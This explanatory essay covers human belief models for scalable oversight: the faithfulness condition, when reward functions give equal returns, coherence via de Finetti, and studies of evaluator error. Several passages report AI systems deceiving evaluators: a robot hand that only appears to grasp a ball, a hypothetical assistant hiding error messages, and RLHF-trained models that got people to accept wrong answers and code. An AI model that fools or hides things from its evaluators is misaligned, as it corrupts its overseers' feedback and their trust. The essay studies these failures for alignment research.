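# Reward equivalence as a constraint on models of human evaluators' beliefs about features

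## What is a model of an evaluator's beliefs about features?

A human belief model is a mathematical description of what a person evaluating an AI system believes the system did. It belongs to research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer fully follow. Scalable oversight is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. Lang and Forré (2025) proposed human belief models in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* to help interpret human feedback. People who misjudge what a system did will give misleading feedback, but that feedback may still reveal what they value to someone who knows how they misjudged the system's behaviour.

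### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows a good formula for that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses people's judgements instead. The system, a simulated robot or a player of Atari video games, acts in its environment, and a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The person marks which clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that they cannot compare them. An algorithm then looks for the reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to behaviour, that best predicts these choices. The system trains on that function while the person continues comparing new clips.

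This works well on tasks that people can judge at a glance. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but the result was much less elegant, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers have since used variants of the method to tune language models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

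However, the comparisons only carry information about the behaviour as the person understood it. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to have a grip on video. The evaluators valued the right outcome, a grasped ball, but they were wrong about depth, so they approved of the behaviour and the training rewarded it. A milder version of this problem may have occurred in the Atari game Qbert, where the system never got past the first level on human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

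Lang and colleagues describe a case closer to how people use AI systems now. An assistant installs software for a user and can send error messages where the user will not see them. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant never attempted the installation or failed at it and hid the error. If the user interprets the lack of errors optimistically, the assistant learns to hide them. The paper also shows more generally that when the evaluator's view depends on the behaviour in a fixed way, an algorithm that takes the evaluator's choices at face value favours whatever behaviour looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best behaviour.

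OpenAI's engineers drew thick white lines into the robot hand's scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. Engineers can make this kind of change when they know what the evaluators are missing and have a way to show it. Lang and Forré instead leave the view as it is and try to model what the evaluator concludes from it. High marks for a hand in front of a ball then count as evidence that the evaluator values grasping, rather than having a hand in front of a ball.

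### The parts of the model

A *trajectory*, written ξ, is one complete possible course of behaviour in an environment. A *feature* is a property of trajectories that the evaluator cares about and that can be present to some degree, such as the number of bugs in a program, or whether the hand holds the ball (1 if it does, 0 if not). The *true feature strengths* λ(ξ) are a list of numbers that record how strongly each feature is present in ξ. The *reward function* R is a list of the same length that gives the value of one unit of each feature. Lang and Forré call the map λ the ontology and R a reward object.

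The *return* of a trajectory is its value:

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two lists, which multiplies each feature's strength by its reward and adds up the products. A shopping bill is calculated the same way from quantities and unit prices.

The evaluator does not have λ(ξ) to hand. What they get is an *observation* o, which may be the whole trajectory, a clip of it or some other partial view. From it they form a *feature belief* ε(o), a list that records how strongly they believe each feature to be present. Their *evaluation* of the observation is

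evaluation(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

The value of each feature is the same as before, but the evaluation uses the feature strengths that the evaluator believes in instead of the true ones. For the robot hand, a single feature, "holds the ball", is enough, and we can let its value be 1. Its true strength is 0, so the return is 0. The evaluator is convinced that the hand holds the ball, so the evaluation is 1. An evaluator who thinks the odds are about even might have a belief of 0.5 and give an evaluation of 0.5.

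A *belief model* consists of what a learner must know or assume before it can interpret feedback in this way: the set of features, the maps λ and ε, and a space V of possible reward functions. It does not include the evaluator's actual R, which the learner is trying to find out. V may contain every list of numbers of the right length, or only some of them if the learner already knows something about what the evaluator values.

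### Four programs and a reviewer

Suppose an AI system writes a short program and a human reviewer judges it. Three features matter: the total number of bugs, the number of security bugs and the number of other bugs. Only four programs are possible: one with no bugs, one with a security bug, one with a bug of another kind, and one with both. Their true feature strengths, with the features in the order above, are (0,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (2,1,1).

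The reviewer's reward function is R = (0,−1,−1), which subtracts one point for each security bug and one for each other bug. The reviewer cares about the total number of bugs, but the first weight is zero because the other two already penalize every bug. Penalizing the total as well would count each bug twice.

Now suppose the reviewer reads the first three programs correctly but misses the security bug in the last one, perhaps because the other bug caught their attention. They can see all of the code but fail to understand part of it. Lang and Forré discuss a similar case, in which an evaluator does not detect a vulnerability in code.

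| Program | True feature strengths | Return | Reviewer's feature belief | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0,0,0) | 0 | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| Security bug | (1,1,0) | −1 | (1,1,0) | −1 |
| Other bug | (1,0,1) | −1 | (1,0,1) | −1 |
| Both bugs | (2,1,1) | −2 | (1,0,1) | −1 |

In the last row, the return is 0·2 − 1·1 − 1·1 = −2 and the evaluation is 0·1 − 1·0 − 1·1 = −1. A learner that treats evaluations as returns would conclude that the program with two bugs is no worse than a program with one. Training a system on that conclusion would not discourage it from adding a security bug to code that already has a bug.

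A learner with the right belief model can do better. Let the unknown reward function be (a, s, b), where the three weights are for all bugs, security bugs and other bugs. The learner infers from the evaluation of the second program that a + s = −1, and from the evaluation of the third that a + b = −1. The evaluation of the last program, −1, adds no information, because the learner knows that the reviewer thought that program had only one ordinary bug. The true return of the last program is 2a + s + b, which is the sum of the two equations, so the learner can work out from the reviewer's evaluations that the return is −2, even though the reviewer gave the program −1.

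The calculation depends on returns and evaluations both being linear in R. If R doubles, every return and evaluation doubles. If R is the sum of two reward functions, each return or evaluation is the sum of its values under those two functions. For instance, (0,−1,−1) is (0,−1,0) plus (0,0,−1). Under (0,−1,0), the program with both bugs has a return of −1 and an evaluation of 0, since the reviewer sees no security bug. Under (0,0,−1), both are −1. The program's total return is therefore −2 and its total evaluation is −1, as in the table.

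### Why beliefs about features

The 2024 model of Lang and colleagues described the evaluator's mind in more detail. In that model, the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible sequence of environment states, given what they have observed, and judges by the expected return. This is manageable for the software installation, which the paper reduces to a few states. It is much less plausible for an assistant that browses the web, runs tools and leaves logs of thousands of lines. Nobody has probabilities over all the ways such a session might have gone, and a person supervising a system more capable than themselves may be unable to understand even one full state.

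Lang and Forré moved from state sequences to features because a reviewer can think "one bug, nothing to do with security" without any opinion on what the machine's memory contained at each step, and these coarser thoughts produce the mark. The change loses little. A standard reward function, which assigns a number to each state and sums the numbers over time, fits the new form if every state becomes a feature whose strength is the number of visits to it. Probabilities over sequences also fit, because averaging the feature strengths over the sequences gives a feature belief. The new model is also looser than the old one, since its definition doesn't require a feature belief to correspond to any behaviour that could actually occur.

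### What the framework assumes

The value of a trajectory is a sum over features, so no choice of R over the three features can express that a security bug and an ordinary bug are disastrous together if each is harmless alone. Adding a fourth feature, "has both kinds of bug", would fix this, but the model would then also need to include the reviewer's belief about that feature. Lang and Forré name linearity as an assumption that later work should relax.

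The model assumes that feature beliefs do not depend on R, so reviewers with different values believe the same things about the same code. This is a strong idealisation, because people look harder for what they care about. Take a reviewer with R = (0,−5,−1), for whom a security bug is five times as bad as another bug. According to the model, they also believe (1,0,1) about the last program and evaluate it at −1. A real reviewer with those priorities might well search for security holes first, find this one, and evaluate the program at −6. Evaluations would then no longer be linear in R, and the learner's equations above would be wrong.

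The framework also assumes that the learner observes evaluations directly as numbers, whereas the feedback that Christiano and colleagues collected consists of choices between clips. Choices can still reveal the differences between evaluations if people choose by the rule built into Christiano and colleagues' algorithm. Under this rule, the probability of preferring one option to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their values. If those values are the reviewer's evaluations, d = 1 for the clean program and the one with both bugs, so the reviewer prefers the clean program in about 73 per cent of comparisons. If they had noticed the security bug, d would be 2 and the figure about 88 per cent. With enough comparisons, a learner can infer the differences from the frequencies of these choices. It cannot infer the evaluations themselves from choices alone, since adding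 the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, but in this example the clean program has an evaluation of 0 under every reward function, which fixes the constant.

All of this requires the choice rule to be right. Lang and colleagues, who use a version of it, say that it is false in practice. They defend it as an optimistic simplification because real feedback is likely to cause at least as much trouble. Christiano and colleagues had already needed to add a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

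### The condition

The learner's equations do not single out one reward function. The reviewer's marks fit both R = (0,−1,−1) and R = (−1,0,0), the second of which subtracts a point for every bug regardless of its kind. This ambiguity is harmless because the two reward functions give each of the four programs the same return. In this example, the reviewer's evaluations are also the same under both, even for the program they misread. With a different pattern of mistakes, the evaluations could differ between two reward functions that give every possible program the same return. Lang and Forré call a belief model *faithful* if, whenever two reward functions give every possible trajectory the same return, the evaluator gives every observation the same evaluation under both. They do not assume that human evaluators meet this condition.

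## When do two reward functions give equal returns?

Faithfulness only constrains an evaluator when two different reward functions have *equal returns*, meaning that they give every possible trajectory the same return. If no two different reward functions have equal returns, every belief model is faithful, however confused the evaluator is. The strength of the condition therefore depends on how common such pairs are.

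Take two reward functions R and R′, and let D = R − R′ be their difference. Since returns are linear in the reward function, for every trajectory ξ

⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ − ⟨λ(ξ), R′⟩ = ⟨λ(ξ), D⟩

R and R′ have equal returns on every possible trajectory if and only if D has a return of zero on all of them. Such a D is a *zero-return reward function*. Lang and Forré describe the set of these functions as the kernel of the ontology. In linear algebra, the kernel of a linear map is the set of everything the map sends to zero. Adding any zero-return reward function to R produces another reward function with the same returns, so this set determines all pairs of reward functions with equal returns.

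### Redundant features

A reward function whose weights are all zero always gives zero return. Other zero-return reward functions exist exactly when the features are linearly dependent across the possible trajectories, meaning that some weighted sum of the feature strengths, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero on every possible trajectory. Those weights are a zero-return reward function.

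In the example with four programs, the total number of bugs equals security bugs plus other bugs. The weights (1,−1,−1) therefore give every program a return of zero, since the four returns are 0, 1 − 1, 1 − 1 and 2 − 1 − 1. The reviewer's weights (0,−1,−1) and the alternative (−1,0,0) differ by (1,−1,−1), so they give equal returns.

Only two of the four lists of feature strengths are independent, since the list for the clean program is all zeros and the list for the program with both bugs is the sum of the other two. With three features and two independent lists, one dimension of freedom remains, so every zero-return reward function here is a multiple of (1,−1,−1). The reward functions with the same returns as the reviewer's therefore have the form (t, −1−t, −1−t). One of them is (10,−11,−11), which adds ten points for every bug and subtracts eleven for the same bug under its own feature.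 A learner can rule out such functions by restricting the space V. If it knows that the first weight is zero, only (0,−1,−1) remains.

This dependence follows from what "total" means and holds in any environment, but others hold only because of what is possible in a particular environment. If the system could only write the clean program and the one with both bugs, every program would have as many security bugs as other bugs, and (0,1,−1) would also have zero return. This would no longer be true if the system could also write a program with only a security bug, because that program's return under (0,1,−1) is 1.

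### Rewards for steps

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a *Markov decision process*. In each state, the system chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A classical reward function assigns a number to each *transition*, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. In Lang and Forré's framework, each transition is a feature whose value is the number of times it occurs. If later rewards count for less, a transition at step t adds γ^t to this count instead of 1, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1.

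Suppose a system can travel from a start to a goal through either place m or place n. The four transitions are, in order, start–m, m–goal, start–n and n–goal. The feature strengths are (1,1,0,0) for the m route and (0,0,1,1) for the n route.

Let R = (1,0,0,0) give a reward of 1 for the first step of the m route, and let R′ = (0,1,0,0) give a reward of 1 for the second. Under both, the m route has a return of 1 and the n route has a return of 0. The zero-return reward functions are those of the form (x,−x,y,−y), where the rewards for the two steps of each route cancel. The features are dependent because a system that takes one step of a route always takes the other, even though no two features have the same meaning.

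### Potential-based shaping

The same pattern appears in much larger environments, and researchers found it while working on a different problem. Training is slow if the reward only comes at the end of a long task, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. This can go wrong, as it did when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for heading towards a goal without penalizing it for heading away. The rider learned to circle near the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

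Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra rewards and proposed a safe form. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for each transition from s to s′ the change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides about the paper, illustrates the idea with a simplified bicycle. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so repeating them forever earns more than reaching the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the way also add 3 for a step forward, but they subtract 3 for a step back. The round trip then earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

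Potentials have this effect because of a *telescoping sum*. Without discounting, a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T collects the extra reward

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the two at the ends remain. Similarly, a hiker's net climb depends on where the hike starts and ends, not on the path. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) made this resemblance precise by defining a form of calculus in which shaping is a gradient. They also gave a rule for picking one reward function from each family whose members differ only by shaping.

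With discounting, the total extra reward is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If trajectories go on forever, the first term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The system can't influence where it starts, so this shift doesn't change its best course of action. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Unless we assume more about the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make the system learn worse behaviour. Jenner and colleagues later strengthened this converse.

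A change to the reward function can shift the returns without changing the best course of action, so the returns are equal only if that shift is zero. In the two-route environment, if m has a potential of 1 and every other place has 0, the step into m earns 1 and the step out of m loses 1. Adding these amounts to R′ gives R, and the returns stay the same because the potential is zero at the start and at the goal.

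### The exact result

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which classical reward functions share a return function. They assume finitely many states and actions, trajectories that never end, and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. A task that finishes moves into a terminal state, which the system never leaves and which pays nothing. Under these assumptions, two reward functions have equal returns if and only if they differ by a combination of two changes:

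- potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at every possible starting state and every terminal state
- any change at all to the rewards of transitions that occur in no possible trajectory.

On transitions that do occur, two reward functions R and R′ with equal returns can differ only by shaping. Suppose some path leads from a starting state to a state s. Adding any possible continuation to that path gives a complete trajectory, on which R and R′ have the same return. The path contributes the same amount to the difference between the two returns whichever continuation follows, so all the continuations must contribute the same amount as well. The difference in return from s onwards therefore depends only on s, and we can use it as the potential of s. At a starting state the path is empty, so the potential is zero. The reward for a transition from s to s′ is the return from s onwards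 minus the discounted return from s′ onwards, so R and R′ differ on it by the discounted potential of s′ minus the potential of s.

Two reward functions can differ on transitions that never occur and still give equal returns. No trajectory in the two-route environment jumps directly from the start to the goal. If we added the jump as a fifth feature, its strength would be zero on both routes, so a reward of a million for it would change neither return. That reward would still matter a great deal to an evaluator who believed they had seen the jump.

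### What the ends of trajectories do

The theorem does not cover Lang and Forré's setting, where all trajectories have the same finite number of steps, but the telescoping sum still applies. With a fixed horizon, its last term no longer goes to zero, so without discounting, shaping leaves returns unchanged only if Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is zero on every possible trajectory. If there is only one starting state, we can set its potential to zero, because adding a constant to all the potentials doesn't change their differences. Every state in which a trajectory can end must then have a potential of zero too.

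In the two-route environment, every trajectory ends at the goal, so the potentials of m and n can take any value. This is why (x,−x,y,−y) has two free numbers, x and y. If the system could also stop at m, a trajectory ending there would have a return of 1 under R and 0 under R′, and the two reward functions would no longer have equal returns.

Sometimes the only zero-return reward function is the one that assigns zero to every step that can occur. Suppose the system always takes two steps and can wait where it is on either of them. A zero-return reward function must assign zero to waiting at the start, since the system can do that twice. It must also assign zero to the step from the start to m, which can follow a single wait. From m, the system can either wait or go on to the goal, so both of those steps must get zero too. The same reasoning applies to n. Every belief model with these features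 is therefore faithful, even one in which the evaluator gets everything wrong.

With a fixed horizon, rewards can also cancel in ways that ordinary potentials cannot produce. Suppose a lamp starts off and, in three steps, switches on, off and on again. If switching on earns a reward of 1 and switching off earns −2, the return is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. No potential that depends only on the lamp's state produces these rewards, since without discounting it would give opposite rewards for switching on and off. A potential that also depends on the step can produce them by taking the values 0, 1, −1 and 0 in turn. The course notes *Reward Shaping* attribute such time-varying potentials to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). If we allow them, the argument about continuations also applies to fixed horizons, with a potential for each combination of state and step.

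### Stricter and looser equivalences

Having equal returns is one of several ways in which two reward functions can be equivalent. A stricter definition also requires equal returns on every fragment of a trajectory. Single transitions count as fragments, so, as Skalse and colleagues show, the two functions can differ only in the rewards they give to impossible transitions. R and R′ are not equivalent in this sense, because the fragment from the start to m has a return of 1 under R and 0 under R′. People who judge a clip by the rewards inside it would judge that fragment differently under R than under R′.

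Most uses of a reward function don't require exact returns, so looser notions of equivalence are more common. Suppose a second reviewer minds security bugs a little more than other bugs and has the reward function (0,−3,−2). The other rows of the table are related to this function in increasingly loose ways.

| Relation to the first row | Reward function | Clean | Security bug | Other bug | Both bugs |
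|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (0,−3,−2) | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Equal returns | (−1,−2,−1) | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Same returns up to scale | (0,−6,−4) | 0 | −6 | −4 | −10 |
| Same ordering | (0,−10,−2) | 0 | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| Same best program | (0,−2,−3) | 0 | −2 | −3 | −5 |

Two reward functions can also give returns that differ only by a nonzero constant. This cannot happen with the four programs, because the clean one has a return of zero under every reward function, but adding (1,0,1,0) in the two-route environment raises both returns by 1. Skalse and colleagues show that such shifts correspond to potentials with the same value at every starting state. The choice rule from Christiano and colleagues' algorithm also leaves this constant undetermined. Lang and colleagues point out that this does not affect which behaviour is best, since the constant changes every return by the same amount.

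If we defined faithfulness with a looser notion of equivalence, more pairs of reward functions would count as equivalent, and the evaluator would have to treat the two functions in each of those pairs alike. Agreement up to a constant is too loose for this condition. A perfectly accurate evaluator's evaluations are the returns themselves, so its evaluations of two such reward functions would differ by that constant, and it would fail the condition.

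We could instead require only that when returns shift by a constant, evaluations shift by the same constant. This is still a further requirement. Suppose a person watches one clear and one blurred video of the m route. They believe (1,1,0,0) after the clear one and (0.5,0.5,0,0) after the blurred one, without considering that the system might have gone through n. They give each video the same evaluation under R as under R′, as equal returns require. But if we add (1,0,1,0) to R, their evaluation of the clear video rises by 1 and that of the blurred one by only 0.5. Rescaling adds no such requirement, because evaluations scale along with the returns.

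The same ordering of trajectories is a worse basis for the condition, because it doesn't include how far apart the returns are. Suppose the second reviewer thinks a program is equally likely to be clean or to have a security bug. With the reward function (0,−3,−2), they value it at −1.5 and prefer it to a program with an ordinary bug, at −2. With (0,−10,−2), they value it at −5 and prefer the ordinary bug. Both reward functions rank the four programs identically, yet the reviewer is right to change their mind, because the possible security bug is much more serious under the second. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues note that the ordering of trajectories is not enough to find the best behaviour in environments that involve chance.

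We can learn even less from optimal policies about how an evaluator should judge anything other than the best behaviour. Writing the clean program is optimal under both (0,−3,−2) and (0,−2,−3), but reviewers with these reward functions should disagree about whether a security bug is worse than an ordinary one. A condition that required them to agree would rule out anyone who reads the code correctly.

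## Can an evaluator be wrong or incoherent and still satisfy the condition?

An evaluator can badly misjudge what an AI system did and still be faithful. Lang and Forré prove that if V contains every reward function, a belief model is faithful exactly when every feature belief is in the *span* of the true feature strengths of possible trajectories, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. The weights can be any numbers, including negative ones, so the span contains many beliefs that nobody should hold.

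### From faithful to exactly right

We can compare the condition with three stricter ones. In order, starting with the weakest, a feature belief ε(o) can be:

- *faithful*, if it is a weighted sum of true feature strengths, with any weights
- *coherent*, if it is the average of true feature strengths under some probability distribution over possible trajectories, so that no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1
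- *correct on average*, if that distribution gives each trajectory its actual probability, given the observation
- *exactly right*, if it equals the true feature strengths of every trajectory that could have led to the observation.

A belief that meets one of these requirements also meets the weaker ones. The set of all coherent beliefs is the *convex hull* of the true feature strengths.

In the example with four programs, a belief is faithful if its first number, the total number of bugs, is the sum of the other two. It is coherent if the other two numbers also lie between 0 and 1, since no program has more than one bug of each kind. Suppose the system has written the program with both bugs, whose true feature strengths are (2,1,1). The table shows five beliefs a reviewer might form about it. The two reward functions have equal returns, and both give this program −2.

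| What the reviewer sees | Feature belief | Evaluation under (0,−1,−1) | Evaluation under (−1,0,0) | Strictest requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | (2,1,0) | −1 | −2 | none |
| Full code | (3,3,0) | −3 | −3 | faithful |
| Full code | (1,0,1) | −1 | −1 | coherent |
| "Tests failed" | (4/3, 2/3, 2/3) | −4/3 | −4/3 | correct on average |
| Full code | (2,1,1) | −2 | −2 | exactly right |

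The first reviewer counts two bugs and recognizes one as a security bug, but believes there are no non-security bugs. Only one of these three numbers is wrong, but this is the only belief in the table that violates the condition. The reviewer who misses the security bug and believes (1,0,1) gets two numbers wrong and satisfies it. Faithfulness depends on whether the numbers are consistent with each other, not on how close they are to the truth.

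The belief (3,3,0) describes a program with three security bugs, which the system cannot write, but it is still faithful because it is three times (1,1,0). The belief (0,1,−1) describes a program with one security bug, minus one other bug and no bugs in total. It is also faithful, because it is the difference between (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). But an evaluator who believes they saw the impossible jump in the two-route environment violates the condition, because the jump has a strength of zero in every weighted sum of true feature strengths.

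In the fourth row, the reviewer sees only a message that the program failed its tests. Suppose the system writes each of the four programs equally often and every program with a bug fails. Given a failure, each of the three programs with bugs has a probability of 1/3, and the average of their feature strengths is (4/3, 2/3, 2/3). This average is wrong about each program, since none has two thirds of a security bug. But the evaluation of −4/3 is the average of the three returns, −1, −1 and −2, so the reviewer's errors cancel over many programs. A reviewer who assumed that every failed test meant a single ordinary bug would also be coherent, but would rate failed programs a third of a point too high on average.

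### Coherence as a limit on evaluations

Another description of coherence uses only evaluations and returns. A feature belief is coherent if and only if, for every reward function, the evaluation is no higher than the best possible return.

One direction follows from linearity. If ε(o) is an average of true feature strengths with probabilities p(ξ), then

⟨ε(o), R⟩ = Σ p(ξ) G(ξ) ≤ max G(ξ)

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it.

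For the other direction, suppose ε(o) lies outside the convex hull. With finitely many trajectories, the hull contains a point c closest to ε(o). Let R = ε(o) − c, which points from c towards the belief. No trajectory can lie further in this direction than c. If one did, we could move slightly from c towards it, stay inside the hull and get closer to ε(o). Every return under R is therefore at most ⟨c, R⟩, while the evaluation is ⟨c, R⟩ + ⟨R, R⟩, which is larger. This is called a separating-hyperplane argument because no trajectory lies on the same side as the belief of the flat surface through c at right angles to R.

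For (3,3,0), the closest coherent belief is (2,1,1), so R = (1,2,−1). Under this reward function, the four programs have returns of 0, 3, 0 and 3, and the evaluation is 3 + 6 = 9. A reviewer with these values would rate the program three times as high as the best program the system can write.

A coherent evaluator also never rates anything lower than the worst possible return, since the upper limit holds for −R as well. But a single reward function may not be enough to detect an incoherent belief. A reviewer who believes (2,2,0) and has the reward function (0,−1,−1) gives an evaluation of −2, which is the correct return of the program with both bugs. The incoherence would show only with a different reward function, such as (0,1,0), for which the reviewer's evaluation would be 2 when the best possible return is 1.

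### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same result in the 1930s by thinking about bets. In his setup, a person names a price for each of several uncertain quantities, then must buy or sell them at those prices in whatever amounts an opponent chooses. De Finetti called such a price a *prevision*, and he called a set of previsions coherent if no combination of trades guarantees the person a loss. According to his theorem, previsions are coherent exactly when they are the expected values of the quantities under some probability distribution.

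In a belief model, the uncertain quantities are the features, the possible outcomes are the trajectories, the prices are the feature belief, and the amounts are the reward function. The person pays the evaluation, ⟨ε(o), R⟩, and receives the return, ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩. Coherence rules out the case where the evaluation is higher than every possible return, because the person would then lose on every trajectory.

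Faithfulness rules out only some of these guaranteed losses. A zero-return reward function is a combination of trades that pays nothing in any outcome, and a faithful evaluator prices it at zero. The reviewer who believes (2,1,0) would pay 1 for the combination (1,−1,−1), which is worth nothing whichever program the system wrote. If V contains every reward function, every violation of faithfulness exposes the evaluator to a guaranteed loss of this kind. The reviewer who believes (3,3,0) is also exposed to a guaranteed loss, but still prices worthless combinations at zero.

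A faithful evaluator can also assign the wrong value to a combination that always has the same nonzero value, as the viewer of the blurred video does in the two-route environment. That viewer's belief is half the feature strengths of the m route, so it is faithful, but it is incoherent because its weights add up to only 0.5.

Lang and Forré suggest that the weights in the sum are like the evaluator's degrees of belief in the different trajectories, which would make ε(o) an expected value. They add in a footnote that the weights are usually neither unique nor a probability distribution. For (2,1,1), we can put a weight of 1 on the program with both bugs, or a weight of 1 on each of the programs with a single bug, and only the first choice is a probability distribution. For (3,3,0), no choice of weights is a probability distribution. We can therefore interpret a feature belief as an expected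 value exactly when it is coherent. In the earlier model of Lang and colleagues, the evaluator starts from probabilities over trajectories, so the evaluator's feature beliefs are always coherent and therefore faithful.

### The conjunction fallacy

People often make incoherent probability judgements. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who, as a student, cared deeply about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be more likely to be both, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

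It may seem that anyone who makes this mistake must violate faithfulness, but they need not. Let the features be A (Linda is a bank teller), B (she is a feminist) and "A and B". The four possible cases have these strengths:

- neither: (0,0,0)
- only A: (1,0,0)
- only B: (0,1,0)
- both: (1,1,1)

The last three are independent, so they span the whole space. Every belief about these features is then a weighted sum of true feature strengths, and no belief can violate the condition.

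Suppose a participant believes (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). This belief requires weights of 0.3 on "both", 0.6 on "only B" and −0.2 on "only A". The negative weight would be a negative probability, so the belief is incoherent. We can also see this from the reward function (−1,0,1), which subtracts a point for A and adds one for "A and B". Its return is −1 if only A is true and 0 in the other three cases, but the participant's evaluation is 0.2.

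This changes if we add a fourth feature, "A but not B". In every possible case, the strength of A is the sum of the strengths of "A and B" and "A but not B". The participant's belief can only be faithful if they give the new feature a strength of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so any ordinary probability for it would violate the condition. The participant's first three judgements haven't changed, but the model now has a zero-return reward function. Whether the conjunction fallacy counts as a violation therefore depends on which features the evaluator cares about, and on whether whoever builds the model has listed them correctly.

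### An undetected vulnerability

Lang and Forré give an example of an evaluator who misses a security problem. The features are, in order, vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. The evaluator reads four blocks of code and believes their feature strengths are (0,1,0,1), (0,0,1,1), (0,3,0,2) and (0,0,0,1). The last block contains a vulnerability, so its actual feature strengths are (1,0,0,1).

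The evaluator never believes that they have seen a vulnerability, so their evaluations would be the same however much they liked or disliked vulnerabilities. A learner could conclude that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities and still match all the feedback. The model is therefore not *complete*, meaning that reward functions with equal evaluations don't always have equal returns. Faithfulness is the converse condition, that reward functions with equal returns have equal evaluations.

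The true feature strengths of the four blocks are independent and span the whole space, so an evaluator who reads the first three blocks correctly satisfies the condition whatever they believe about the last one. Their belief that the last block is (0,0,0,1) is also coherent if the system could have written valid code with no vulnerability, no syntax error and no simplicity, because they have then mistaken the block for a possible program that (0,0,0,1) describes accurately.

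In their next example, Lang and Forré add a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. The learner can now work out how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, even though the evaluator still misses the one in the other block.

Real programmers make similar mistakes. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which people who solved security-related tasks with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure. Such a belief is coherent even when it is false, because secure code is possible.

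### People misled by AI output

Training on human feedback might make such mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained two small language models on automated stand-ins for human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs, and its stand-in was whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

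The team then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. The students could write their own tests and run the code. Neither group knew whether an output was produced before or after the training.

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their outputs more often. They accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 per cent after it. With a different stand-in for human approval, the figure rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent, although the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, which were harder to read. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test a student wrote,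 while those from after it could pass all three to five of the student's tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have known the right answer. The reward models, which scored the answers in training, did not see the passages. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this in one of the two question-answering set-ups, accuracy rose during training. They had also switched models and asked the new one to reason before answering, and these changes seem to have mattered too. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward went up.

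The original team replied that cutting text short is common in training, and that withholding the passage imitates a judge who has no time to check it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they doubt that similar problems explain most of the effect for programs. Their criticism makes it less clear how often ordinary training produces misleading answers, but it does not undermine the finding that people accepted many of the wrong answers they saw.

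Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people also defer to a system that nobody has trained to persuade them in particular. In their first study, 192 participants each discussed four difficult two-choice questions with a language model they knew was usually right. Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Their final accuracy was 71 per cent, below the 75 per cent the model had scored when asked directly. In a second study, participants became more confident in a model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online.

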